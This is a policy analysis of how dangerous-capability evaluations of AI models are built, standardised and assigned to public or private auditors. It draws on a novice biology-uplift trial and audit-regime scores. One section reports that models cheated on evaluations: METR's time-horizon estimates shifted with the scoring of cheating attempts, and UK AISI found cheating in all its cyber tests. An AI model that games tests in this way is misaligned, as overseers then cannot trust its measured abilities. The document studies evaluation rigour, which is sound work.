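The best evidence on whether biology tests predict what people can do comes from a randomised trial that Active Site, a research non-profit, ran in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. It was a human-uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet only.

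Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training but no protocols and no help from staff. Three of their five tasks made up a core sequence modelled on building a virus from its genetic code: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that cannot replicate by itself. Assessors judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from. The models dated from mid-2025 and included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, all without safety classifiers.

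In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, 4 of the 77 participants with AI help (5.2%) completed the core sequence, against 5 of the 76 with the internet only (6.6%). A gap that small could easily arise by chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, with the widest gap in growing cells (69% against 55%), and slightly worse at assembling DNA (16% against 18%).

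Because so few people finished, the researchers also fitted a statistical model after the study that pooled the evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that novices with AI succeeded on a typical task at about 1.4 times the internet-only rate, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI making novices anywhere from about a quarter less successful to about 2.6 times as successful.

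The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect on novices, but weak evidence against a moderate one. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the difference. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, an 80% chance would require more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as took part. The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it.

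### Why the screen and the laboratory disagree

Novices using many of the same models did much better on computer-based problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours to work on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). An official who had seen only this study would have expected a large effect in the laboratory.

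One explanation for the discrepancy is that laboratory work takes skills that text does not convey well. This fits with participants in both groups of the trial rating YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Another explanation is that novices don't know how to use the models. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions. Leading experts averaged 22%, novices with AI scored 28%, and recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. The novices evidently failed to get, or to accept, much of what the models could offer. But in the trial's cell-growing task, people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed, so more practice of the same sort might not have helped.

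The models also gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread participants' conversations and notebooks for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. The original analysis had credited 56 people in the AI group with requesting the correct materials for the DNA task, but many of them had also requested wrong pieces of DNA. Only 12 of the 56 (21%) completed the task, which made it look as if most failures happened at the laboratory bench. However, only 29 were using both the right pieces and the right method by their last attempt, and the 12 who succeeded are 41% of those 29.

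Some failures that had looked like a lack of manual skill may therefore have come from bad advice, which better models could correct. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that people who used the wrong DNA might have failed in the lab even with the right DNA. SecureBio also built the Virology Capabilities Test, so it has some interest in an explanation that means computer-based tests are still informative. Still, the notebooks are direct evidence of what participants tried.

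Simulated tests can also understate what a model can do. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a model wrote scripts for a laboratory robot, and all three physical experiments assembled the DNA correctly, a better record than in simulation. This is likely because in the physical experiments, researchers returned error messages to the model until its script ran, whereas in simulation the model did not always check its own work. Three experiments are too few to establish a success rate.

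The gap between test results and real-world outcomes should therefore be graded as high in biology, and the trial also leaves the route to harm uncertain. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the steps into one project. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), stresses that the trial directly addressed only one threat model. Studying whether AI helps expert teams design new weapons would be much harder, because such teams are hard to recruit and success in novel research is hard to define.

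### How far apart the forecasts are

Before the trial's results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core sequence without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters the most accurate, at 8% and 16%. This ranking is only suggestive because the groups were small.

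Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely it was that in 2028 people would cause, deliberately or by accident, a disease outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1tn of damage. The median answer was 0.3%. A quarter of the forecasters answered 0.005% or less, and a quarter answered 1% or more. The second figure is 200 times the first, which counts as high uncertainty on the scale above.

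The gap between the forecasts is wide enough that it can determine whether an evaluation is worth buying. If the damage is $1tn, the expected loss is $50m on the lower forecast and $10bn on the upper. A better evaluation that cut the probability by a fifth would save $10m or $2bn respectively, so at a price of $60m it would be worth buying only on the upper forecast. The real saving would probably be smaller, since some of the risk comes from laboratory accidents unrelated to AI.

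When 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the trial's results, their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Nine raised their estimate, 26 lowered it and 30 kept it the same. Their estimates also moved closer together, but the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the results, so some of the agreement may be conformity.

An earlier survey gives further reason for caution about such numbers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median estimate among 46 experts was a 0.3% annual risk of a human-caused epidemic, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants thought this would not happen until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. If the experts' conditional forecast had been reliable,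 the later survey's median should have been nearer 1.5%, but it was again 0.3%. The panels and the exact questions differed, so this does not prove inconsistency, but it suggests that asking people what they would believe after some future result is a poor substitute for asking them again once it arrives.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* links capability to risk more explicitly. If AI raised the share of science graduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also let them plan a worrying attack, the report's model estimates that the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Expected deaths would rise by 12,000 a year, a loss equivalent to about $100bn. Dividing the added deaths by the added probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, an assumption that can be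 disputed separately from the rest. The novice trial is relevant to only part of the calculation, since its participants planned no attacks and worked with a simpler virus.

### Two opposite lessons

Stein and colleagues conclude that auditors should be independent when the risk is highly uncertain. They would let a company choose its own auditor only if the risk is well understood and the test procedure is standardised. Otherwise they want a public body, or an auditor it appoints, to do the audit. The less anyone knows about what a proper test looks like, the easier it is to get away with a lenient one. They also advise AISIs to do audits themselves, to build expertise and reduce the uncertainty.

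Thurnherr and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, although the two papers share three authors. They argue for funding several third parties to test whether a model could help with biological weapons, partly because there are many uncertain ways it could do so. If nobody knows the right test, an institute that builds only one may well build the wrong one. They add that governments tend to be cautious with taxpayers' money, whereas private firms, especially start-ups, are more willing to try methods that may fail. Of their three worked examples, the one assigned to government has medium uncertainty and the other two have high.

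These positions conflict less than they seem to. Stein and colleagues focused mostly on who collects and judges evidence, and they expected all types of auditor to help develop evaluations. Publicly funded third parties could also provide much of the independence that Stein and colleagues want. The remaining dispute is whether to have one public developer or several publicly funded ones, and the answer depends on how often different evaluators make the same mistake.

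### What several evaluators add

Suppose each evaluator misses a real danger 30% of the time. If three of them make their mistakes independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

If three evaluators each miss 30% of dangers independently, the chance that all three miss a given danger is 2.7%. If they share a blind spot half the time, so that they all miss the danger or all catch it, that chance rises to 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 2.7%, or about 16%. Hiring more evaluators of the same kind barely helps, because even with ten the chance is still about 15%. A single evaluator that missed only 15% of dangers would do as well as all ten.

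Adding evaluators also produces more false alarms. If each one wrongly reports a danger 10% of the time, and these errors are independent, at least one of three will do so 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). A decision-maker could require two of the three to agree before acting, but that brings back most of the missed dangers.

| Arrangement | Chance of missing a real danger | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
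| One evaluator | 30% | 10% |
| Three independent evaluators; one alarm is enough | 2.7% | 27% |
| Three that share a blind spot half the time; one alarm is enough | 16% | 27% |
| Three independent evaluators; two must agree | 22% | 2.8% |

If 10 out of 100 models were dangerous, one evaluator would catch seven of them and wrongly flag nine harmless models. Three evaluators with the partly shared blind spot would catch about eight and wrongly flag 24. Using three evaluators is a poor choice if every alarm blocks a release. It is a much better one if an alarm only prompts a closer look, because the extra false alarms then take up some of the evaluators' time but don't block a product.

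Different evaluators could realistically share the same blind spots. Hong and colleagues reviewed earlier public studies of people using AI for biology and found that most covered planning and finding information on a screen, while the rare hands-on studies were small, short or both. Three evaluators who followed common practice would all have lacked laboratory evidence. The METR author also notes that many benchmark scores appear highly correlated across subjects, so another set of questions may add little. A funder that wants evaluators' errors to be independent should therefore commission different routes and methods. For instance, one team could study novices at the bench and another could study experts using design software. The funder could also keep the teams from seeing each other's designs until they have finished.

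The case for several evaluators is strongest when the route to harm is uncertain. If the doubt is about whether a test predicts real outcomes, one large trial may be a better use of the money. If three organisations had split the 153 novices among three different experiments, each group would have had about 25 people, of whom one or two might have completed the core sequence. According to METR, the trial cost $1.9m and took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and finding skilled staff was a bigger obstacle than money. The METR author therefore wants the field to pool its efforts in dedicated teams. More testing of either kind would reveal little about how many people want to carry out an attack, and a government's intelligence services may know more about that than any evaluator.

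### How grading goes wrong

Officials may mistake an unfamiliar risk for a dangerous one. A high grade for uncertainty means that the harm could be much larger or much smaller than the best estimate. For example, some forecasters put the risk of an outbreak at 0.005%, while others answering the same question put it at 1%. Uncertainty can still raise the expected harm. Forecasts of 0.005%, 0.3% and 1%, weighted equally, average about 0.44%, which is above the middle forecast because the 1% forecast raises the average so much. It is sensible to record the best estimate and the range separately, so that readers can see whether an alarming grade reflects evidence of harm or a lack of evidence.

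The opposite mistake is to treat a null result, a finding of no significant difference, as proof of safety. The novice trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, and anyone citing it as proof of safety should mention that. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk, because models can become more useful with better tools and more skilled users. "No significant uplift" also describes the difference between two groups, not the level of ability in either. Nine of the 153 novices completed the core sequence, five of them without any AI, though they had a laboratory and materials that an attacker would have to find.

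A grade that is right when an official assigns it can also be wrong a year later. AI companies launched four frontier models while the trial was running, and its results appeared six months after it ended. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that they cope better with poorly written questions. This is a reason to expect more uplift if the trial were repeated, but it doesn't measure that uplift. *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026) gives a reason for doubt, because on its tasks frontier models could handle many individual operations in DNA assembly but did not reliably combine them into a complete, working design. A failed plan typically looked complete and well reasoned, and only someone who already knew what the experiment required would have noticed the error, so a novice would probably miss it.

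An official should therefore record each grade's date, the models it is based on and the event that would trigger a review, such as a new model passing a test that earlier ones failed. The METR author proposes running trials about every six months, with quicker tests for each new model in between. This could work for a model that stays on a company's own servers, because the company can strengthen its safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. The company cannot do this once it has published the model's weights, so those models have to be reviewed before release.

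## How far the test method is standardised

A dated grade helps a later reviewer only if the reviewer can find out how the evaluators tested the model. Standardisation is how far a test follows agreed, documented procedures that others can repeat with comparable results. Some methods leave records that a stranger could follow, while others depend on what a few skilled people happened to try. This affects who should develop an evaluation, because the less standardised the method is, the more of the developer's work others have to take on trust.

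### Low, medium and high

Thurnherr and colleagues grade three evaluations on this criterion, two as low and one as medium, without defining the grades. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) offer more precise terms in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a RAND working paper. An evaluation has internal validity if its result is true of the test setting and not a product of flaws in the method. It has external validity if the result also holds in other settings. It is reproducible if the same data, code and conditions give consistent results, and portable if other organisations can easily run it on their own systems.

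An official can turn these ideas into four checks for an outsider who has the developer's records but can't question its staff:

- Documentation. Do the records show the tasks, prompts, tools, elicitation and exact model version in enough detail to run the test again?
- Repeatability. Does a second run on the same model give the same score, within a margin stated beforehand?
- Agreed scoring. Is there a written rule for partial successes, refusals and cheating, and do other evaluators of the same risk use it?
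- Replication. Has a team that had no part in the design run the test and got a comparable result?

Standardisation is high if all four answers are yes. It is medium if a stranger could repeat the test from its records, but evaluators haven't agreed on the scoring or nobody has replicated the result. It is low if a stranger couldn't repeat the test, or would get a very different score each time. The list deliberately leaves out external validity, which belongs under the uncertainty grade. A multiple-choice quiz can pass all four checks and still fail to predict what people can do in a laboratory.

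The trial of 153 novices in Massachusetts rates medium on this scale. Its researchers described their tasks and scoring, but nobody has repeated it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out common principles for such experiments, but notes that few standard instruments exist for measuring AI's effect on human performance. Two human-uplift studies can therefore follow the same design principles but use different tasks and scales.

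Calling two test results comparable also requires specifying how far apart they can be. Suppose two teams each write 100 questions of the same difficulty, and a model can answer half of all such questions. Chance alone will produce a gap of anywhere from zero to 14 percentage points between the two scores in 19 cases out of 20. Each team would need about 770 questions to reduce that upper limit to five points. A ten-point gap between two small tests is therefore no evidence that either team did bad work.

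### What a contract cannot specify

Low standardisation causes trouble whenever one organisation relies on a test that another has built. Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny analysed the general problem in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), using prisons as their main example. A government can specify cell size in a contract, but it can't fully specify how well guards must treat inmates.

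In the model, whoever runs a service can work on cutting its cost, which also lowers its quality, or on improving its quality. A private contractor can cut costs without approval if it follows the letter of the contract, and it keeps all the savings. To be paid for an improvement, it has to renegotiate, and in the model it then gets half of the value. A government employee needs approval for either change and gets a smaller share, because the government could carry out part of the idea without that employee.

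Suppose an AISI buys a cyber evaluation. The contract can state the number of tasks and the delivery date, but not how hard the contractor must try to draw out the model's full ability. If the weaker test caused $5m in expected harm to the public, the contractor would still gain the $200,000 it saved by stopping early. A salaried employee would need the institute's permission to stop early, and the institute would refuse.

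Suppose a better elicitation method would take $100,000 of effort to develop and be worth $300,000 to the public. The contractor can expect half of that value, $150,000, so it develops the method. An employee who can expect only a quarter, $75,000, has no financial reason to do so.

Hart and colleagues conclude that the case for doing work in-house is strongest when cost-cutting does serious damage that a contract can't prevent and innovation matters little. The case for contractors is strongest when a contract or competition can control cost-cutting, or when innovation matters a great deal. An unstandardised misuse evaluation fits neither case well, because cost-cutting could do serious damage and is hard to detect, but the field also needs better methods. The model therefore can't determine who should develop such a test, but it does explain why the answer changes as a method matures, since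 a contract can require anything an outsider can check.

An AI company that develops its own test keeps whatever it saves by skimping on the work, as well as any benefit from a lenient result. The model leaves out professional pride and reputation, which restrain companies and contractors to some extent.

Spot checks can deter skimping with a smaller penalty if the test method is standardised. Suppose a second team repeats one evaluation in four. If the method is standardised, the team can prove skimping 80% of the time, so a contractor that skimps has a 20% chance of being caught. A penalty of just over $1m would then outweigh the $200,000 saving. If the method is so loose that the team can prove skimping only 20% of the time, the chance falls to 5% and the penalty would have to exceed $4m. A small evaluator might be unable to pay that much, and might refuse a contract with such a penalty.

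If the test method is immature, an AISI can still get some protection from a contract that entitles it to the complete logs, including failed elicitation attempts, and lets it have someone else repeat a sample of the work. These terms don't guarantee a good test, but they make flaws harder to hide.

### Why methods need several developers

Keeping development inside government because methods are not yet standardised might leave them unstandardised for a long time. An institute can document and rerun its own test, but it can't independently replicate its own work. Thurnherr and colleagues expect private organisations to be important where a "science of evaluations" needs replication by several independent groups. They also suggest that AISIs bring developers together so that best practices emerge faster. However, they note that meetings limited to established organisations exclude newcomers,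 while meetings with no entry requirements may be less useful.

Joint testing exercises run by AISIs show that replication is growing slowly. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), the British institute ran the main cyber tests in a February 2025 exercise, and there is no record that the EU AI Office ran any. In a later exercise, the British institute again led the work, but the EU office and the Australian institute also ran their own cyber tests. Because these public bodies cooperate closely, the exercises are a weaker check than replication by a group with no ties to the tests' designers.

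More evaluation developers will not help much if each keeps its methods to itself. Stein and colleagues point out that the private organisations with the best access may have no incentive to share what they learn, citing oil companies' research on climate change and Enron's auditors. They want public bodies to have a right to information from auditors as well as from the companies they audit. A funder can apply the same principle by requiring grant recipients to publish their methods.

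Not everything about a misuse evaluation can safely be published. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI safety institute argues for as much transparency as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods, but would withhold sensitive details such as biological or cyber datasets and successful ways round a model's safeguards. These could help an attacker, and a published test can also end up in a model's training data. But people can't judge the quality of questions they haven't seen. For the most sensitive evaluations, an outside reviewer with clearance will therefore have to make the four checks, and few people will be able to replicate the evaluations.

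### How loose methods change a result

In June 2026 METR estimated the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. Time horizon measures general ability, not misuse, but these estimates show how much one scoring rule can change a result. If a company had promised extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 40 hours, the choice of scoring rule would have determined whether the promise applied.

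The spread comes from how evaluators count cheating. In a simplified example, suppose a model attempts a task 100 times, passing 40 times honestly and 30 times by cheating, and failing the other 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator discards those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. A time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to half. Because tasks range from minutes to many hours, a moderate change in success rates can multiply the estimated horizon.

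The right way to score cheating depends on the purpose of the test. If a test measures whether a model can do honest engineering work, cheating should probably count as failure. In a cyber evaluation, a model that breaks into the scoring system instead of the intended target has still shown some hacking skill. It makes sense to report the result under each scoring rule and to choose, before the test, which rule the decision will be based on. UK AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so evaluators can't treat the problem as rare.

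Results also vary for reasons other than scoring. Paskov and colleagues cite research in which rewording the questions or changing the format of a test substantially altered the results. On one set of science questions, scores varied across ten runs even when the wording stayed the same. They also criticise Meta's safety test of Llama 3, which measured whether the model complied with harmful requests. The test did not account for users cheaply removing the safeguards by fine-tuning, which was possible because Meta had released the weights.

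Comparisons between models and people are unreliable too. A claim that a model outperforms virologists, for example, depends on how well evaluators tested the virologists. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* reviewed 115 human baselines, the scores against which evaluators measure models, and found shortcomings in both method and documentation.

### Where standards stand in late 2026

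The EU's AI Act already requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". But *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) reports that in October 2025 experts had not reached a consensus on any biosecurity evaluation. The EU's code of practice for these companies asks them to show that their evaluations have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, which are three of the four qualities that Paskov and colleagues had proposed. The code does not specify which tests would meet these criteria.

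The most practical guidance on running tests is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, from July 2026. The network's ten members include the UK, the US, the EU and Japan, and the document is meant for third-party evaluators. It covers automated evaluations, in which software or another model grades the answers. Evaluators should:

- divide the questions into a handful for exploring, 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% that they leave untouched until the final run;
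- keep full logs of the model's answers and of the grading, with the model version, provider and settings;
- check a sample of automated grades against human judgement;
- label each version of the test and report the uncertainty in the results.

These rules would make many tests easier to check, but they can make the final score less precise. If a team with 200 questions keeps a quarter of them for the final run, it has only 50, and a score near 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. The document describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and recommends calculating in advance how many questions a test needs.

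It also accepts that evaluators can't standardise everything. They should always score answers in the same way, but they may need different prompts for different models, because a prompt that suits one model may not show what another can do. Misuse evaluators usually want to know the most a model could do for an attacker, so they have to allow the prompts to vary.

The larger gap is in what the document covers. It excludes attempts to defeat safeguards, tests of AI agents, expert assessments and human-uplift studies, which together make up much of misuse evaluation. It also excludes building an evaluation and interpreting the results, so it standardises only how the simplest tests are run. UK AISI says in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that the network will turn next to best practice on agents.

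NIST's *Outline* (2025) proposed a draft standard on AI testing that would define terms, explain their limits and help organisations match methods to their objectives. NIST planned to pass the draft to the committee that represents the United States at ISO and IEC, the international standards organisations, where NIST would have no special control over the outcome. The draft would not prescribe particular methods, because NIST thought the field was developing too fast. The proposed definitions are still useful. NIST reserves "testing" for a strictly specified, repeatable procedure and treats it as one kind of evaluation among many, so an expert's improvised attacks on a model would count as evaluation but not as testing.

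Other documents deal with what evaluators should report. STREAM is a standard for what companies' model reports should say about tests of dangerous capabilities, beginning with chemical and biological ones. It describes itself as version 1 and invites others to improve it. A report that follows STREAM gives readers a better basis for judging a test, but even a very detailed report may not let them replicate a test that used a private version of a model or private software. A test can also be weak even if the company reports it clearly.

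*AEF-1* (Stosz and colleagues, 2025) sets minimum requirements for the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members include METR, RAND and SecureBio. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that the European AI Office has endorsed the standard's key provisions. *AEF-1* would help with problems such as the rushed access that outside testers described in 2026. But it doesn't specify which test to use, so an evaluator could meet every requirement and still measure the wrong thing.

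AI companies have written guidance as well. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, has published reports on how its members assess dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI issued a playbook on third-party evaluation in May 2026. This guidance is useful because companies know the practical difficulties better than anyone, but it leaves the choice of test largely to the companies being tested and binds nobody else. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) warn that policymakers cite evaluations as if they were standards produced through expertise, deliberation and consensus, although the companies that sell AI play a large part in designing and promoting them. An official told that a company followed "industry best practice" should therefore find out who wrote the guidance.

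| Guidance | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| International network's best practice | How to run and record automated tests | Building tests, interpreting results, agents, safeguards, human-uplift studies |
| *AEF-1* | Minimum conditions for third-party evaluators | The choice and quality of the test |
| NIST's proposed standard | Terms and a process for choosing methods | Particular methods |
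| STREAM | What to report about a dangerous-capability test | Whether the test is good, and often whether others can replicate it |
| Company and industry guidance | Working practices that companies can adopt | Independent agreement on methods |

Agreement on the remaining questions may be hard to reach. A two-round Delphi study with 121 participants found that companies, auditors and regulators wanted different evaluation practices. In a Delphi study, participants answer questions separately, then answer again after seeing a summary of the group's answers. The study probably comes from Evals-consensus, which *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes as a pre-registered attempt to build consensus among people from government, industry, academia and evaluation practice. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a review of evaluation practices that its authors were already using in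 a Delphi exercise of this kind.

Such differences are to be expected, because a regulator wants a result it can defend in public, while a company also cares about cost and trade secrets. Who sits on a standards committee therefore matters. Companies may write a standard that leaves out the records an outsider needs, and regulators working alone may require work that adds little to safety.

### From public inspectors to private ones

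Other industries have moved from public to private auditing as their methods became more standardised. Stein and colleagues report this pattern for aviation, life sciences, healthcare, and cyber security at nuclear plants and government contractors. Public bodies started with close access to companies' information and used what they learned to write more standardised guidelines. Over time, private auditors took over work that officials had done. In telecommunications and the cyber security of power grids, companies sped up the process by sharing technical information with one another.

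In these cases, the government could hand over work because it had first learned enough to describe good work. This order matters for AI because a government that started with private auditors might never learn this, and would then struggle to tell a good audit from a bad one. But tight budgets or lobbying may also have contributed to the handover, which Stein and colleagues' descriptive study can't rule out.

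Governments also hand over only part of the work. Since the late 1990s, the US Food and Drug Administration has let accredited outside organisations review certain lower- and moderate-risk medical devices, but it makes the final decision itself. Aircraft certification remains largely public.

Aviation also shows how delegation can go wrong. The Federal Aviation Administration allows approved employees of aircraft manufacturers to check compliance on its behalf. After investigating two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX that killed 346 people, the transport committee of the US House of Representatives criticised excessive delegation to Boeing and the conflicts of interest that came with it. The flight-control software involved in both crashes was new to the 737. A regulator has reason to delegate checks that follow familiar procedures, but those procedures give much less assurance about a new feature.

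Governments should therefore delegate AI evaluations one method at a time. Automated question sets could go to private evaluators early, and Stein and colleagues see a possible market for them under public oversight. Improvised attacks that use white-box access to a model are poorly suited to early delegation, because nobody has yet agreed on what a thorough attempt involves. If a model gains an ability that the existing test never measured, a public body may need to take part again until evaluators understand the new risk.

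AI also leaves less time to learn than aircraft did. The international network began in November 2024 and took 20 months to produce its first best-practice document, on the easiest kind of evaluation. AI companies released several generations of models in that time, so the process that worked for aircraft may produce guidelines for models that nobody uses any more.

### The danger of fixing a standard too early

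Paskov and colleagues argue that rigid standards could do harm in a field where methods are still changing. Benchmarks become less reliable as their questions leak into training data, and old tests don't cover new routes to harm as they appear. A company that has passed the official test can also claim to have done its duty, even if its staff know the test is out of date.

An early standard also affects what evaluators build next. Thurnherr and colleagues want public bodies to tell evaluators which tests they need, but warn that overconfident and specific expectations could discourage experiments with other tests. The International Network describes a related problem with automated grading, which favours abilities that are easy to score over those that evaluators care about. In biology, for example, a standard based on multiple-choice questions would be cheap and repeatable, but it might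 draw money away from laboratory trials that could show whether the questions matter.

Waiting to standardise also causes problems. EU law already requires companies to use standardised protocols, so without an independent standard they will use their own. Until there is one, outsiders can't compare results, and small evaluators have to invent procedures that others have already worked out. Even a flawed common test gives researchers something to criticise and improve.

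The danger of a standard depends largely on what it specifies. Rules about logs, version labels, scoring decisions and statistical uncertainty are unlikely to become harmful when models change, because better tests will need the same records, whereas rules that name particular tasks, prompts or threat models can go out of date within months. Governments can therefore make record-keeping compulsory early, while letting evaluators compete over what to test and how to draw out a model's abilities. Paskov and colleagues propose a standing group of independent researchers within the EU's AI institutions to keep the standards current.

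If a government needs a named test, it can set in advance the conditions under which the test loses its official status. One condition is saturation, when the leading models all score so highly that the test no longer separates them. Another is evidence that the questions have appeared in the models' training data. If replacing the test means changing a law, officials may have to accept results from a test they know has stopped working.

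## Weighing the three criteria together

An official who has graded externality, uncertainty and standardisation may find that the grades point to different developers. For instance, the harm could be catastrophic, while the test is easy for any competent outsider to repeat. Thurnherr and colleagues list the three grades beside each of their examples and state a conclusion, but do not explain how they combined the grades. Stein and colleagues, whose framework Thurnherr and colleagues adapted, are more explicit about this and published enough data for a reader to redo the arithmetic.

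### Criticality, efficiency and the choice of auditor

Stein and colleagues start with criticality, which covers the potential harm to outsiders, uncertainty about the risk, the cost of verifying a company's claims, and the sensitivity of the information an auditor would see. The more critical an audit is, the more it needs an auditor independent of the company. This could be a public body or a private auditor that a public body appoints.

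The rule at this step is that a company may choose its own auditor only if the risk is well understood and the testing is standardised, both together. Standardisation therefore matters here, even though it is not one of the four factors.

The official next considers efficiency, which matters more when criticality is low. This means asking who already has the staff, expertise and access, or could acquire them quickly. The number of audits matters because a regulator can inspect every nuclear plant but not every new radio device. If there are many audits and the auditors don't need sensitive information, Stein and colleagues would let private firms do the audits.

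In the last step, the official matches these needs to a type of auditor:

- Public bodies are usually independent and can insist on access, but they expand slowly and may lack niche skills.
- Private auditors appointed by a public body bring specialists, who have a reason to do good work if they want to be appointed again. Tendering takes time, however, and they may need security clearance.
- Private auditors chosen by the audited company can expand fastest, but leniency may win them repeat business.
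- A company's internal auditors know the product best and are the least independent.

Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take a direct part in testing AI models when the work involves national-security risks, sensitive information and access to a model's internals. They would leave black-box benchmarks, audits of a company's governance and many security audits to a private market under public oversight.

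Their logic is less helpful for deciding who should develop a test than for deciding who should run or judge it. A public body helped develop the rules in at least eight of the nine regimes they studied, so there was hardly any variation for the four factors to explain. Thurnherr and colleagues use a version of this framework to decide who should develop an evaluation, a question on which the original cases provide little evidence.

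### Nine regimes, graded from one to three

Eight of the nine regimes are American. The other is the European Union's regime for large online platforms. Stein and colleagues gave each regime a grade of 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high) on seven factors: the four that make up criticality, plus public attention, market concentration and how specialised the auditors' skills are. They based most of the grades on proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for things that are hard to measure directly. The proxies for criticality were:

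- for harm to outsiders, the impact and likelihood of a related event in the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023);
- for uncertainty, the total length of the relevant ISO standards and the share of standards still in draft;
- for verification cost, how invasive the testing is, from checking a product's logic on paper to trying it out in real use;
- for sensitivity, the strictest secrecy rules that apply to information about the product.

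Cyber security at nuclear plants averaged 2.66 across all seven factors, aircraft certification 2.43 and accounting 1.43. The nuclear figure is slightly wrong because the summary counts only six grades. The seven grades in the detailed tables average 2.57. Stein and colleagues gave advanced AI a range of 1.7 to 2.86 because they thought several of its grades could reasonably be higher or lower.

The three extra factors are weak indicators of how critical an audit is. Public attention, for example, mainly affects whether a government can get the money to hire auditors. An average of the four criticality grades is therefore more useful for deciding how much independence an audit needs.

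| Regime | Harm to outsiders | Uncertainty | Verification cost | Sensitivity | Average of these four | Published average of all factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cyber security | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.66 |
| Aircraft certification | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.43 |
| Medical software | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.25 | 2.29 |
| Power-grid cyber security | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2.0 | 1.86 |
| Defence contractors' cyber security | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.75 | 1.86 |
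| Radio-frequency devices | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.75 | 1.43 |
| Large online platforms | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
| Accounting | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.43 |
| Credit ratings | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Advanced AI | 1–3 | 2–3 | 2–3 | 1–3 | 1.5–3.0 | 1.7–2.86 |

Stein and colleagues also ranked the nine regimes by how much of the auditing is done by public bodies. Nuclear cyber security came top, followed by aviation and medical software, with credit ratings last. This order is close to that of the four-factor averages, with a rank correlation of about 0.91 (1 is an exact match and 0 is no relationship).

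### How far the pattern depends on a few grades

Two of the grades for harm look inconsistent. Stein and colleagues use an accident involving dangerous goods as the proxy for medical software, and public disorder as the proxy for online platforms. They list both events as having a "limited" impact and a likelihood of 1–5%, yet they grade medical software as high and online platforms as low. Their published cut-offs put any limited impact with a likelihood below 5% in the low category.

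Changing medical software's harm grade to low reduces its average from 2.25 to 1.75 and the rank correlation to about 0.82. The mistake could instead be in the impact or likelihood entry copied from the register, so anyone who relies on the scores should check both against the 2023 edition.

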